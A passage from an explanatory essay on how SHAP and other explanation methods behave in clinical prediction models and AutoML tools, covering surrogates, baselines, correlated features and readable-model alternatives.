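Even if 60 out of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 60% die, the doctor still has to judge whether the patient whose lactate may be high because of a seizure is typical of that group. Testing the model separately on patients with recent seizures would help, but few hospitals would have enough of them, and the next patient will be unusual in some other way. Cinà and colleagues suggest that an explanation might reveal, for example, that the model had treated a laboratory result as harmless when the clinician found it worrying.

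A supporter of testing could answer that the doctor doesn't need a SHAP chart for this. A list of the model's inputs would show that it uses lactate and has no input for seizures, which is enough to raise the doubt. The chart adds an estimate of how much lactate mattered to this prediction, which could be valuable only if it is accurate and doctors use it well.

Critics also object to the comparison with drugs. Blackman and Veerapen quote an argument that drug trial results carry over to ordinary practice better than test results for models, because a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand left many of the photographs unusable. Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures come from the model and its training data, and that a model can give a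 sensible-looking explanation and still be wrong. They suggest that doctors compare a patient with the people in the training data, as they would with the participants in a drug trial. The Epic model supports their reply, since local testing revealed that its performance varied between hospitals.

Cinà and colleagues have a different objection to the comparison with X-ray machines and drugs. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, because someone has to understand how the machine can fail. In their view, we also shouldn't imitate our ignorance of how a drug works if we can gain understanding with reasonable effort and expense. They add that trials are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to discard clinically implausible models before starting one.

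Finally, an accurate model helps patients only if people make better decisions with it. Blackman and Veerapen quote critics who make this point against London, noting that people respond differently to an algorithm's output than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice. A slightly less accurate model could therefore do more good if doctors understood it well enough to know when to overrule it.

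### Models that a person can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. Her main reason is that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model for every patient, one could make predictions with the explanation alone and discard the model. A doctor given a black box with an explanation therefore has reason to doubt the explanation as well as the model.

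This objection also applies to SHAP values, because nobody can reconstruct the model from them, even though they add up exactly to the prediction. A doctor who reads "lactate: +30, age: +20" cannot work out what the model would predict if the same patient were younger. With a points score, the doctor can remove the points for age and look up the new total.

Rudin denies that simple models generally predict less well than complex ones on tables whose columns have a clear meaning. Many models often predict about equally well on the same data, and some of them are likely to be simple. Blackman and Veerapen summarise a further argument, that some complex models score highly because they overfit, which means they learn quirks of the test data that don't recur elsewhere. A model constrained by its structure or by medical knowledge might stay more accurate in a new hospital.

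Supporters of readable models often cite the pneumonia case mentioned earlier. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, partly so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but the researchers noticed the misleading asthma pattern in the readable rules that another program had learned from the same data. The network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned, so the researchers preferred a simpler model.

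Caruana and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem with a readable model that was about as accurate as the complex ones they compared it with. Doctors can see and change its separate term for asthma. A SHAP chart of the neural network might also have shown the effect of asthma, but it would not have provided a term to correct. The team would have had to retrain the network and then check whether the pattern was gone.

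Automated tools can also build readable models. AutoScore, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds points scores like those doctors already add up at the bedside. It ranks the features, shows how accuracy changes as more of them enter the score, and lets the team stop when another feature adds little. It then divides each measurement into ranges, fits a logistic regression and converts the weights into whole points. The team can move the boundaries between ranges to match clinical practice before testing the score on other patients.

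This simplicity can make a score less accurate. In the earlier example, the risk was 10% with neither feature, 30% with high lactate alone, 20% with age over 75 alone, and 60% with both. A basic points score gives each feature the same number of points whatever the other features are. In log-odds, high lactate adds 1.35 and age over 75 adds 0.81. Adding both to the log-odds of the 10% baseline gives a risk of 49%, so a score that matched the first three risks would underestimate the fourth by 11 percentage points.

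Explainable boosting machines, which belong to the same family as Caruana and colleagues' model, can close that gap. For each feature, they learn a curve that gives the amount to add to the log-odds at each value, so risk can rise slowly and then steeply as lactate increases. The software builds these curves from many small decision trees, cycling repeatedly through the features one at a time. It can then add terms for selected pairs of features. In the example, a term of 0.44 for having both high lactate and the higher age would bring the prediction to 60%.

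A doctor can look at every curve and every pair, which together make up the whole model. This is easy with a handful of features, but with 37, as in the Alzheimer model described earlier, it would mean studying 37 curves and perhaps dozens of pairs, and few doctors would have the patience.

### How much accuracy readable models give up

Readable models often lose little accuracy on tables of clinical data. *A Responsible Framework for Assessing, Selecting, and Explaining Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared eight kinds of model for predicting heart attacks and strokes within five years in 9,635 people with type 2 diabetes. The study found that simple models performed comparably to complex ensembles, and concluded that a penalised logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.705 for each outcome, offered the best balance of accuracy and fairness. However, all the patients came from one clinical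 trial, and the modest AUC may mean that the data contained little for a more complex model to find.

Some results described earlier also support using readable models, such as the Cox model that nearly matched AutoPrognosis in predicting diabetes. But the best AutoML tool clearly beat the best conventional model in the study of stroke patients, although that study was small.

These comparisons favor Rudin's argument more than they should, because a simple type of model is not always readable. The Cox model for diabetes had 109 features, far more than anyone can consider at once. A fair test would compare a complex model with one that doctors can understand, such as a ten-item score.

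The Epic model complicates Rudin's argument for readable models. Its first version was a penalised logistic regression, one of the easiest kinds of model to read. Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into it, while the Michigan researchers complained that it was proprietary and opaque. If everyone had been able to see the weights, someone might have asked earlier why a model meant to give early warning of sepsis used antibiotics as a predictor. But hundreds of hospitals used it anyway, and its tree-based replacement is harder to read and much more accurate. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the trees, because Epic also addressed other criticisms of its methods and allowed local retraining.

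Readable models are at a greater disadvantage with scans and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. For tables, a team can measure the difference. The ensemble at the top of an AutoML tool's list may have only a tiny lead, as in the H2O example. The team could compare it with the best readable model on the list and decide whether any extra accuracy is worth using a model they can't read. Even Cinà and colleagues, who defend explanations of complex models, recommend a simple model whenever possible.

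### Misreading a readable model

London interprets the asthma case differently from Rudin's supporters. Since the model was right about deaths under the usual care, London recommends testing a model for the exact decision it will support and using it only for that decision.

The team also can't learn from reading the model what should replace the asthma term. If nearly all the patients with asthma received intensive treatment, the data contain little information about what would have happened without it, so the new value has to come from medical judgement. The asthma effect stood out because it contradicted what doctors know. London notes that the outcomes of all the other patients reflect their treatment too. A condition that leads doctors to give slightly better care might look slightly less dangerous than it is, and nobody reading the model would notice.

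Readers may also mistake associations for causes. London mentions a model that linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of returning to hospital. The link may help predict who will return, but a doctor can't act on it. Readers can easily make the same mistake with SHAP charts. A readable model may make the mistake even more likely, since a short list of risk factors with points beside them looks a lot like a list of things to treat.

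Supporters of explanations, testing and readable models disagree partly about values, such as what doctors owe their patients. But they should also expect different results from research.

| Position | What the evidence should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Build explanations into the pipeline | SHAP charts describe complex models accurately, and clinicians who see them reject more wrong predictions without rejecting more correct ones |
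| Rely on tested performance | Explanations add little to the decisions of clinicians who know how well a model performs, and local tests catch failures that charts miss |
| Use readable models | Readable models predict about as well as complex ones on clinical tables, and people find faults in them that SHAP charts of complex models hide |

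## Which model the built-in explanation describes

A SHAP chart will mislead a doctor if it describes a different model from the one making the predictions, however accurate the chart is. This can easily happen with AutoML because Tree SHAP can't explain every kind of stacked ensemble. When an ensemble performs best, some tools show charts for another model instead.

### One report, several models

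H2O can turn the results of an AutoML run into a report with one command. If a stacked ensemble came first, the report covers up to three models, according to *Model Explainability*:

- The confusion matrix, which counts correct and incorrect predictions, is for the winning ensemble.
- The variable importance chart, which ranks the features, is for the best model that isn't a stacked ensemble.
- The SHAP summary plot is for the best tree-based model.

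If the best non-stacked model is a neural network, the three charts describe three different models. H2O can't yet calculate variable importance for a stacked ensemble, and it draws SHAP summary plots only for single models. A team that copies all three charts into a paper could easily present them as results for one model.

H2O can also explain the prediction for a single patient. It again uses the best tree-based model, but it lists every model's prediction for that patient, so a careful user can see where they differ. In one run on H2O's example wine data, the top six models were all stacked ensembles. For one wine, the top model predicted a quality score of 5.27. The best tree-based model predicted 5.38, and the SHAP values on the chart would add up to that score.

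Two models can also make the same prediction for different reasons. Suppose an ensemble averages a tree-based model and a neural network, and both predict a 60% risk for the patient from the earlier example, 50 points above the baseline. The tree-based model's SHAP values are 30 points for lactate and 20 for age, while the network's are 10 and 40. Because the ensemble averages the two predictions, its SHAP values are the averages of theirs, 20 for lactate and 30 for age. H2O's chart would put lactate first, although age contributed more to the ensemble's prediction.

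A doctor could check whether the bars and the baseline add up to the prediction on the screen, but in this case they would, so the check would miss the problem. A mismatch isn't proof of a problem either. DataRobot, which sells an AutoML platform, lists several harmless causes in its *SHAP reference*, such as SHAP values expressed in log-odds or a cap on the model's predictions.

### Tools that explain the ensemble itself

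H2O's restriction is avoidable. Driverless AI, a commercial product from the same company, calculates SHAP values for the members of an ensemble and combines them using the ensemble's weights, according to *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*.

Driverless AI takes a different shortcut. It often builds new features from the original ones, for example by merging age and income into one column. It calculates SHAP values for the new columns, then divides each value evenly among the original features that went into it. If it had merged lactate and age into a column with a SHAP value of 50 points, each would get 25, although their Shapley values in the earlier example were 30 and 20. Users can switch on Kernel SHAP to avoid the even split. By default, the tool also approximates the model's predictions to speed up the calculation, which is another reason the values may not add up.

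Google's Vertex AI builds ensembles of trees and neural networks. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, it explains them with "sampled Shapley", which averages over a sample of the orders in which features could be added, rather than all of them. The explanation therefore describes the ensemble that Vertex AI built, with some sampling error. Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* warns that attributions could change dramatically when a user samples more orders.

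DataRobot's current interface offers SHAP for every model. The calculation method depends on the type of model and affects the units. For a model that predicts a probability, the general-purpose method gives SHAP values in probability, while the method for trees usually gives them in log-odds. A SHAP value of 0.3 for lactate could therefore mean a rise of 30 percentage points on one chart and a rise from 10% to about 13% on another.

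DataRobot Classic, the company's older interface, doesn't offer SHAP for ensembles, which DataRobot calls blenders. It explains them only with XEMP, the company's own method, according to DataRobot's *Prediction Explanations overview*. A user who wants SHAP has to select an option before training to leave out the models SHAP can't handle. DataRobot says including those models may give slightly higher accuracy but often makes no difference. The advantage of leaving them out is that the tool can always explain the winning model with SHAP.

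PyCaret, an open-source Python package, explains whichever model the user gives it. Its *Analyze* guide demonstrates the performance charts with a logistic regression and the SHAP charts with XGBoost, so a beginner who copied both examples would get performance figures for one model and explanations for another.

### Permutation importance

AutoGluon explains the winning model by default, even if that model is a stacked ensemble, but it uses permutation importance instead of SHAP. According to AutoGluon's *feature_importance* page, this method shuffles one column, so that each patient gets another patient's value, and measures how much worse the model then predicts. If shuffling lactate lowers the AUC from 0.80 to 0.74, lactate has an importance of 0.06.

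Permutation importance measures how much a feature helps the model predict correctly, while SHAP measures how much the feature changes the predictions, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a model has learned a meaningless pattern in patients' admission numbers. Admission number would get large SHAP values because the pattern changes the model's predictions. But shuffling that column would not make predictions for new patients less accurate, and might make them more accurate, so its permutation importance would be zero or negative. AutoGluon's documentation warns against calculating importance on the training data, where a meaningless pattern can look useful.

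Permutation importance can't explain a prediction for one patient, as Interpret-Community's *Supported Models* page notes. It also doesn't show whether high lactate raises or lowers the risk. If two blood tests carry much the same information, shuffling either one may barely reduce the model's performance, so both can look unimportant. AutoGluon can shuffle several columns together to measure their joint importance.

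Readers may not be able to tell from a chart which method produced it. DataRobot can rank features by average SHAP value or by permutation importance, and can scale both so that the top feature scores 100%. The two bar charts would look much alike, but only permutation importance depends on whether the predictions were correct.

AutoGluon also gives each feature a p-value. A p-value of 0.01 means that a useless feature would produce a result at least this strong about 1% of the time. The AutoGluon documentation describes it as a 1% chance that the feature is useless or harmful, which is a common mistake. If a table contains hundreds of useless columns, a few will probably reach 0.01 by chance.

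### Azure explains an imitation

Microsoft recommends explanations of single predictions to build users' trust in a model. But the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure, its cloud platform, explains a surrogate for that model. It trains a LightGBM model to reproduce the original's predictions, then runs Tree SHAP on this surrogate. This is fast and works for any kind of original model. However, the SHAP values add up to the surrogate's prediction, which may differ from the one the doctor sees.

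A LightGBM surrogate can contain hundreds of trees, too many for anyone to read it the way they read a points score, although Microsoft describes such surrogates as "intrinsically interpretable". Its main advantage here is that Tree SHAP works on it.

The explanation is only useful if the surrogate imitates the original model well. A user asked how to measure this in the GitHub thread *Question. How good is my surrogate model?* (SamiurRahman1, 2022). A maintainer of the software pointed to a built-in function that compares the two models' predictions, but warned that a good match doesn't show that the explanations are accurate. The maintainer suggested a readable model instead for users who can't accept approximate explanations.

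For yes-or-no outcomes, the function returned accuracy, the share of patients for whom the two models give the same answer. This can be misleading when the outcome is rare. Suppose the original model puts only 3 in 100 patients above the 50% cut-off. A surrogate that gave every patient the same low risk would agree with the original model on the other 97 and score 97%. All its SHAP values would be zero, because no feature would affect its output.

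It is better to compare the predicted risks themselves, using R²:

R² = 1 − (average squared difference between the two models' predictions) / (variance of the original model's predictions)

An R² of 1 means the predictions are identical, but a high value still allows large differences. If the original model's predicted risks have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the surrogate's predictions typically differ from them by 6 points, R² is 1 − 36/400, or 0.91. Some patients' predictions would differ by much more than 6 points.

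*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a surrogate can match a model's predictions with a high R² and still predict actual outcomes much less accurately than the model does. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then trained a linear surrogate to imitate it. The surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. But its R² against the actual costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression trained directly on the costs. The surrogate had missed the patterns that made the network worth using, so an explanation of the surrogate would have left them out.

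The match can also be much worse for some groups than for others. In a second test, Eshbaugh trained a network on California housing data from the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of about 0.65 in that range, but 0.29 for the lowest 10% of incomes, which the network hadn't seen in training. Azure's LightGBM surrogates can learn curves and interactions that a linear model can't, so they should usually fit better than Eshbaugh's. A hospital would still need to check the fit separately for small or unusual groups of patients.

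Even a surrogate that makes almost the same predictions as the original model may use different features. Urea and creatinine are both blood markers of kidney function and tend to rise together, so a surrogate could rely on urea to imitate a model that relies on creatinine. Urea can also rise after bleeding in the gut. A doctor who knew about a bleed might discount the prediction because urea was at the top of the explanation chart, even though the original model hardly used it.

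The German research centre DFKI therefore considers it essential to also compare the reasons behind the two models' predictions. A typical check calculates SHAP values for both models and counts how many top features they share. A team would not need a surrogate if it could quickly calculate the original model's SHAP values for every patient, but it could run the slower Kernel SHAP on that model for a sample of patients.

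### Baselines and bias reports

Amazon's AutoML tool, SageMaker Autopilot, gets its explanations from a separate service, SageMaker Clarify. According to Amazon's *SageMaker Clarify explainability with SageMaker AI Autopilot*, Clarify uses a version of SHAP that works on any kind of model, so it needs no surrogate. The AutoML tools also differ in their baselines and in whether a bias report comes with the explanations.

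| Tool | Model explained | Method | Baseline | Bias report in the same output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O AutoML | Best tree-based model | Tree SHAP | Training data, through the trees' branches | No |
| H2O Driverless AI | Final model, including ensembles | SHAP on engineered features, split evenly among the originals | Average output on the training data | Yes |
| Azure AutoML | LightGBM surrogate of the best model | Tree SHAP | Not stated | Yes, if the user switches on the dashboard |
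| SageMaker Autopilot | The model itself | SHAP for any kind of model | User's choice, otherwise found by clustering | No, separate Clarify analysis |
| Vertex AI AutoML | The ensemble itself | Sampled Shapley | User's choice | No, separate step |
| DataRobot, current interface | Any model | SHAP method suited to the model | Average prediction on the training data | No |
| AutoGluon | Best model, including ensembles | Permutation importance | None needed | No |
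| PyCaret | Whichever model the user picks | SHAP or permutation importance | Not stated | No, separate function |

AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* calls the choice of baseline crucial. If the user doesn't choose one, Clarify groups similar rows of the data and calculates a baseline from the groups. With hospital data, the explanation would probably compare the patient with typical patients in the dataset, who may be quite ill themselves. Amazon suggests users could instead choose an average case, or one with a similar demographic background.

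Some default baselines make little sense in medicine. For models that users train themselves and upload to Vertex AI, Google Cloud uses a baseline of zero for every feature unless the user sets another. A SHAP chart would then compare the patient with someone aged zero who has a blood pressure of zero.

Azure AutoML doesn't create a bias report by default, according to Microsoft's *Evaluate automated machine learning experiment results*. The user has to turn on an option to explain the best model before the run starts, and can't use it to add a report to an existing model. A team that decides to check for bias after training must rerun the job or build a separate pipeline. Driverless AI's bias report compares each group with a reference group and, by default, flags ratios below 0.8 or above 1.25. In PyCaret and Vertex AI, users have to request a bias check themselves.

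### Services that are closing

Teams can't assume that built-in explanations will remain available. Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon doesn't plan to add features. AWS's *Clarify availability change* describes what Amazon offers instead:

- For explanations, users can install the open-source SHAP library, which Clarify itself uses, and adapt a sample notebook.
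- For bias checks, they can program the published formulas themselves, using standard Python packages.
- For monitoring after deployment, they can adapt sample systems that run on other Amazon services.

Amazon's managed service Bedrock Evaluations covers only the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, so it doesn't replace Clarify's bias checks or explanations for models trained on tables of patient data.

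Amazon points out that users who write their own checks can test and control the code. A hospital with a good programmer may benefit from this. But the argument for building these checks into AutoML was that many teams have no such programmer. A new Amazon customer now needs someone who can choose the right bias formula and program it.

Google Cloud stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and plans to shut the service down a year later. A clinical tool that gets its charts from the service would then lose them, even if the prediction model kept working.

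### When a stand-in is close enough

One defence of H2O's and Azure's approach is that models trained on the same data learn mostly the same patterns, so a chart explaining one model is a fair guide to another. This is often reasonable when a team is looking for faults in its data. In the stroke study described earlier, almost any accurate model would probably have used the brain-scan score that came too late to inform the decision, and the team could confirm the problem by checking when the scan took place.

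Explaining a prediction for one patient requires a closer match between the model being explained and the model that made the prediction. A doctor who discounts a prediction because the SHAP plot shows a large bar for lactate needs to know that lactate affected the model that made the prediction.

Two models with similar AUCs rank patients about equally well overall, but they can still disagree about many individuals. H2O's report includes a chart of how closely the models' predictions agree. For yes-or-no outcomes, the chart shows how often the models give the same answer. When the outcome is rare, this measure has the same weakness as Azure's accuracy figure.

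The team should first calculate R² between the predicted risks of the deployed model and the explained one, on patients that neither model trained on. They should calculate it for important groups as well as overall, and look at the patients whose predictions differ most. If the predictions match well, the team should then compare the two models' SHAP values for a sample of patients, because the models can predict similar risks from different features.

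If the ensemble is only slightly more accurate, deploying the tree-based model that the chart describes may be simpler. The team would have to recalculate the performance figures, since H2O's confusion matrix is for the ensemble.

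## Whether SHAP values describe a model accurately

Even when a SHAP chart explains the right model, a doctor may read more into the numbers than the mathematics supports. Lundberg and Lee's proof in favour of Shapley values applies only after someone has chosen how to define v(S), the model's prediction when it has only some of the features. Different definitions give different SHAP values for the same patient and model.

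The three conditions in the proof also don't show how the prediction would change if a feature changed, though many readers assume they do. Local accuracy means that the SHAP values add up to the prediction, but a positive SHAP value for lactate doesn't guarantee that the predicted risk would rise if lactate rose. Changing a feature whose SHAP value is zero could also change the prediction.

### Changing the baseline

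In the earlier example, lactate got 30 points and age got 20 because the baseline was a patient with neither risk factor. If the baseline is instead someone who is also over 75 but has normal lactate, for whom the model predicts a 20% risk, lactate accounts for the whole 40-point difference because the two patients don't differ in age.

| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | Lactate | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
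| Normal lactate, 75 or under | 10% | +30 | +20 |
| Normal lactate, over 75 | 20% | +40 | 0 |
| High lactate, 75 or under | 30% | 0 | +30 |
| An equal mix of the first two | 15% | +35 | +10 |

The patient, the model and the 60% prediction are the same in every row, and all four rows are correct. A doctor who wants to know why this patient's risk is higher than that of other patients over 75 needs the second row. If someone entered a normal lactate and ran the model again, the risk would drop from 60% to 20%, and only the second row's value for lactate matches that drop.

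Two hospitals could therefore use identical software and get different charts for identical patients. If one hospital takes its background patients from an intensive care unit where almost everyone has high lactate, a patient's high lactate will get a SHAP value near zero, so a chart is hard to interpret unless it states its baseline.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differed only in how they filled in absent features. Across five datasets, one of them about risks in pregnancy, no version did best on every measure. Setting absent features to zero gave the best result on one test of faithfulness, but the resulting rankings had little in common with those from versions that used real data.

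### Correlated features

Columns in a hospital table often contain overlapping information, and in the extreme case one is a copy of another. Suppose x1 records whether a patient's lactate is high (1) or not (0), and x2 is an exact copy of x1 from a second computer system. Half of patients have a 1 in both columns. The model outputs x1 and doesn't use x2.

The two main versions of SHAP fill in absent features differently. Interventional SHAP takes values from the background patients without regard to the features that are present. Conditional SHAP takes them only from patients who match the features that are present. For a patient with a 1 in both columns, the expected outputs are:

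| Features present | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional version, adding x1 raises the output by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and adding x2 never changes the output, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0. In the conditional version, x2 gives the same information as x1, so whichever comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 0.25, even though the model doesn't use x2.

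A model that instead outputs the average of x1 and x2 gives every real patient the same prediction as before, because the columns always match. The conditional values are still 0.25 each, but the interventional values change from 0.5 and 0 to 0.25 each. Interventional SHAP depends on how the model computes its output, while conditional SHAP depends only on the model's outputs for patients who could exist.

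Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) called this a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", and argued that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether a model uses a suspect column needs the interventional version. A researcher looking for blood markers that carry information about a disease may prefer the conditional version, since it doesn't matter which of two equivalent markers the software picked. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) favoured the interventional version for explaining models, since a model is a program and you can find out what an input does by changing it and leaving the others alone.

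The interventional version is better suited to a doctor who suspects that a seizure has distorted a prediction through lactate. But it runs the model on patients who couldn't exist, such as one with a 1 in x1 and a 0 in x2. In a real table, it might combine a very low haemoglobin with a normal haematocrit, although both measure red blood cells. The training data contained no such patients, so the model's outputs for them may be meaningless, yet they count towards the SHAP values. Conditional SHAP avoids this problem but, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note, is difficult to estimate when there are many features.

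Kernel SHAP, as teams usually run it, is interventional. Tree SHAP falls between interventional and conditional SHAP when it uses the trees' own branches as its baseline, because the branch weights capture some of the correlation between features, but a feature that no tree uses always gets a value of zero.

Neither version fully solves the problem of duplicated information. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that SHAP can break a consistency rule for redundant features when one feature is calculated from another, as body mass index is from height and weight. In the averaging model above, lactate is worth 0.5 in total, but this is split between two columns, so a feature worth 0.3 would rank above both. A team can avoid this by removing copies before training or adding up the SHAP values of related columns.

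### Hiding a feature from the chart

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone could deliberately hide a model's bias by exploiting the unrealistic artificial records that LIME and SHAP create to explain predictions. Their model used only race to predict whether real defendants would reoffend, but switched to a harmless feature when a second component recognised an artificial record. This fooled LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to artificial records similar to the case in question. SHAP was harder to fool, but it often ranked the harmless feature above race.

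Laberge and colleagues (2023) did something similar without changing the model, by choosing background examples that made a sensitive feature look less important. An AutoML tool is very unlikely to do either of these by accident. But a hospital that buys a model shouldn't accept the vendor's SHAP chart as proof that the model doesn't use a particular feature.

### What would happen if a value changed

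Doctors may also read a SHAP chart as a guide to what the model would predict if the patient's values were slightly different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can fail to improve on guessing. Their theorem covers SHAP because SHAP is "complete" (their term for local accuracy) and "linear", meaning that if a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.

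A model with one feature shows why the problem arises. The feature's SHAP value is the patient's prediction minus the average prediction for the background patients. If the model predicts a 30% risk at the patient's lactate of 4, and the average prediction is 10%, lactate's SHAP value is 20 percentage points. That value would be the same whether the predicted risk was still rising at a lactate of 4 or had peaked at 3 and was falling.

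The theorem makes this general. Take a patient, a feature measured on a continuous scale, and a range around the patient's value. Then take any two possible behaviours of the model within that range, such as rising and falling. The theorem has two main assumptions:

- Some of the baseline data lie outside the range.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with a wide choice of simple shapes outside it.

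If someone uses the attribution to decide which of the two behaviours the model has, then whatever rule they use, its sensitivity and specificity (how reliably it recognises each behaviour) can't add up to more than 1 across all such models, a total that a coin flip also achieves.

Most neural networks are flexible enough to meet the second assumption. Linear models aren't, and SHAP describes them correctly. Boosted trees don't quite meet the assumption as stated, because their predictions change in steps, but they could also produce either of the two lactate curves.

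This result concerns the worst case, which models trained in practice may not resemble, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined typical cases. In one family of simple curves, the sign of the attribution was wrong about whether the output was rising or falling for at least a quarter of the models. They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then used SHAP to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to small changes in the feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the tests, and on the tabular datasets, simpler methods that look only at small changes sometimes did much better. None of the tabular datasets held patient records and none of the models were trees, so it is unclear how often SHAP would mislead a doctor in this way about an XGBoost model of hospital deaths.

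The mistake occurs in medical research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that interpreted a Shapley value near zero as evidence that a rule had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment. That doesn't follow, because opposite effects can cancel out.

They recommend changing the input and running the model again instead. A doctor who wants to know what the model would predict at a lactate of 3 can enter 3. Checking many features at once takes more runs. In their example, detecting whether a model is sensitive to small changes in any of ten features takes about 20,000 runs, which a computer can do quickly for most models trained on tabular data. These runs show only how the model's prediction changes, and lowering the patient's lactate might affect the patient differently.

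### A deciding feature with a value of zero

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a definition of feature importance from logic. The definition uses sets of features that guarantee a prediction, meaning that if those features keep the patient's values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. A feature is "relevant" if it belongs to at least one such set that would lose this guarantee if any feature were removed, and "irrelevant" otherwise.

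They found models in which relevant features had a Shapley value of zero, irrelevant features had nonzero values, and irrelevant features ranked above relevant ones. All the features were yes-or-no, and all combinations were equally likely. The Shapley values were exact, so sampling error can't explain the result.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Here it is with the numbers rescaled and clinical labels added:

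| Predicted risk | Normal creatinine | High creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| On dialysis | 40% | 40% |
| Not on dialysis | 10% | 50% |

Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk for every patient on dialysis, whatever their creatinine. The average prediction across the four equally common groups (on dialysis or not, with high or low creatinine) is 35%. For a dialysis patient with high creatinine, adding dialysis first raises the expected risk from 35% to 40%, while adding it after creatinine lowers the risk from 45% to 40%. SHAP averages over the two orders, so dialysis gets zero. Creatinine adds 10 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets 5. The chart would show a bar for creatinine and none for dialysis.

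Létoffé and colleagues show that the same thing can happen in models with continuous inputs and outputs, not only in those with yes-or-no features. An earlier paper, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), attributes the problem to the choice of v(S) rather than to the use of Shapley values as such. Létoffé and colleagues also quote a published defence of SHAP based on the discoveries it has contributed to and its more than 34,000 citations, and they reply that popularity can't establish rigour.

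A better defence is that SHAP measures how far each feature moves the expected prediction from the average. Dialysis raises the expected prediction when the features are added in one order and lowers it in the other, so zero is a correct average. But a doctor who sees no bar for dialysis would probably conclude, wrongly, that it played no part in the prediction.

Létoffé and colleagues propose a different v(S), which is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. Dialysis would then get a score of 1 and creatinine 0. But the scores would no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, or by how much. For a risk model, someone must also decide how big a change in the prediction counts as a difference.

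The new scores and SHAP also rank features differently on ordinary data. On a measure of overlap that is 1 when two rankings match, the average for their top five features was 0.69 to 0.84 for single decision trees, but only 0.05 to 0.43 for boosted trees. This doesn't show which ranking is better, since the two methods measure different things.

### Tests on clinical data

No one knows the correct explanation of a complex clinical model, so researchers test explanations indirectly. One way is to remove the features that a method ranks highly and see how much the prediction changes. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a public database. The researchers trained three kinds of neural network to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis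 (a dangerous complication of diabetes), for nine combinations of model and task. A method scored well if removing its top-ranked features changed the prediction a lot and removing its bottom-ranked features changed it little.

SHAP beat a random ranking in all nine combinations and LIME in seven, but lost to integrated gradients in seven. Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along a path from the baseline to the patient's values. These results suggest that SHAP picks out features that matter to a model's output, though often less well than a method designed for that kind of model. However, removing features to test the rankings creates unusual records, which may partly explain the change in the prediction.

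Fan and colleagues also estimated that Kernel SHAP would take 300 hours to explain the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality data, which they called infeasible. That is about eight seconds per patient, which would be acceptable for a doctor looking at one chart but a serious obstacle for a team auditing a whole model.

Another test is to run SHAP twice and compare the results. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the person fixed and changed the random sample of 100 background cases. In data on 392 people from a diabetes study, the top three features for one type of neural network changed by more than the researchers' threshold in 30% of comparisons between runs. The top feature kept its place in about 96% of runs, but in only 70% on a much larger set of consumer credit data. Explanations were sometimes unstable even when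 the model's prediction was confident.

Replacing the random background sample with a few typical cases made the results more consistent between runs. But on the credit data, the resulting charts were further from those that used all the training data as background, so greater consistency doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. A larger background sample is safer but slower. Tree SHAP needs no background sample when it uses the trees' own branches as its baseline.

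*Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* treats agreement between SHAP charts as evidence that clinicians can rely on them. The study used PyCaret to build four models that diagnose a patient's current state and four that predict the state four years later, then compared their SHAP rankings. The abstract reports correlations of 0.61 to 0.94 between the diagnostic and prognostic rankings, but the results table gives 0.39 to 0.91. The correlation between two of the prognostic models was −0.14.

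Low agreement may be appropriate here, because different tasks may call for different features. A method that always listed features in alphabetical order would show perfect agreement, so high agreement doesn't prove accuracy. The study also compared SHAP with permutation importance, and the two methods shared seven of their top ten features for the model that separates Alzheimer disease from normal cognition. Krishna and colleagues (2024) call such conflicts between methods "the disagreement problem". A team that saw only one method's chart wouldn't know that the other method had three different features in its top ten.

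### Equally good models with different charts

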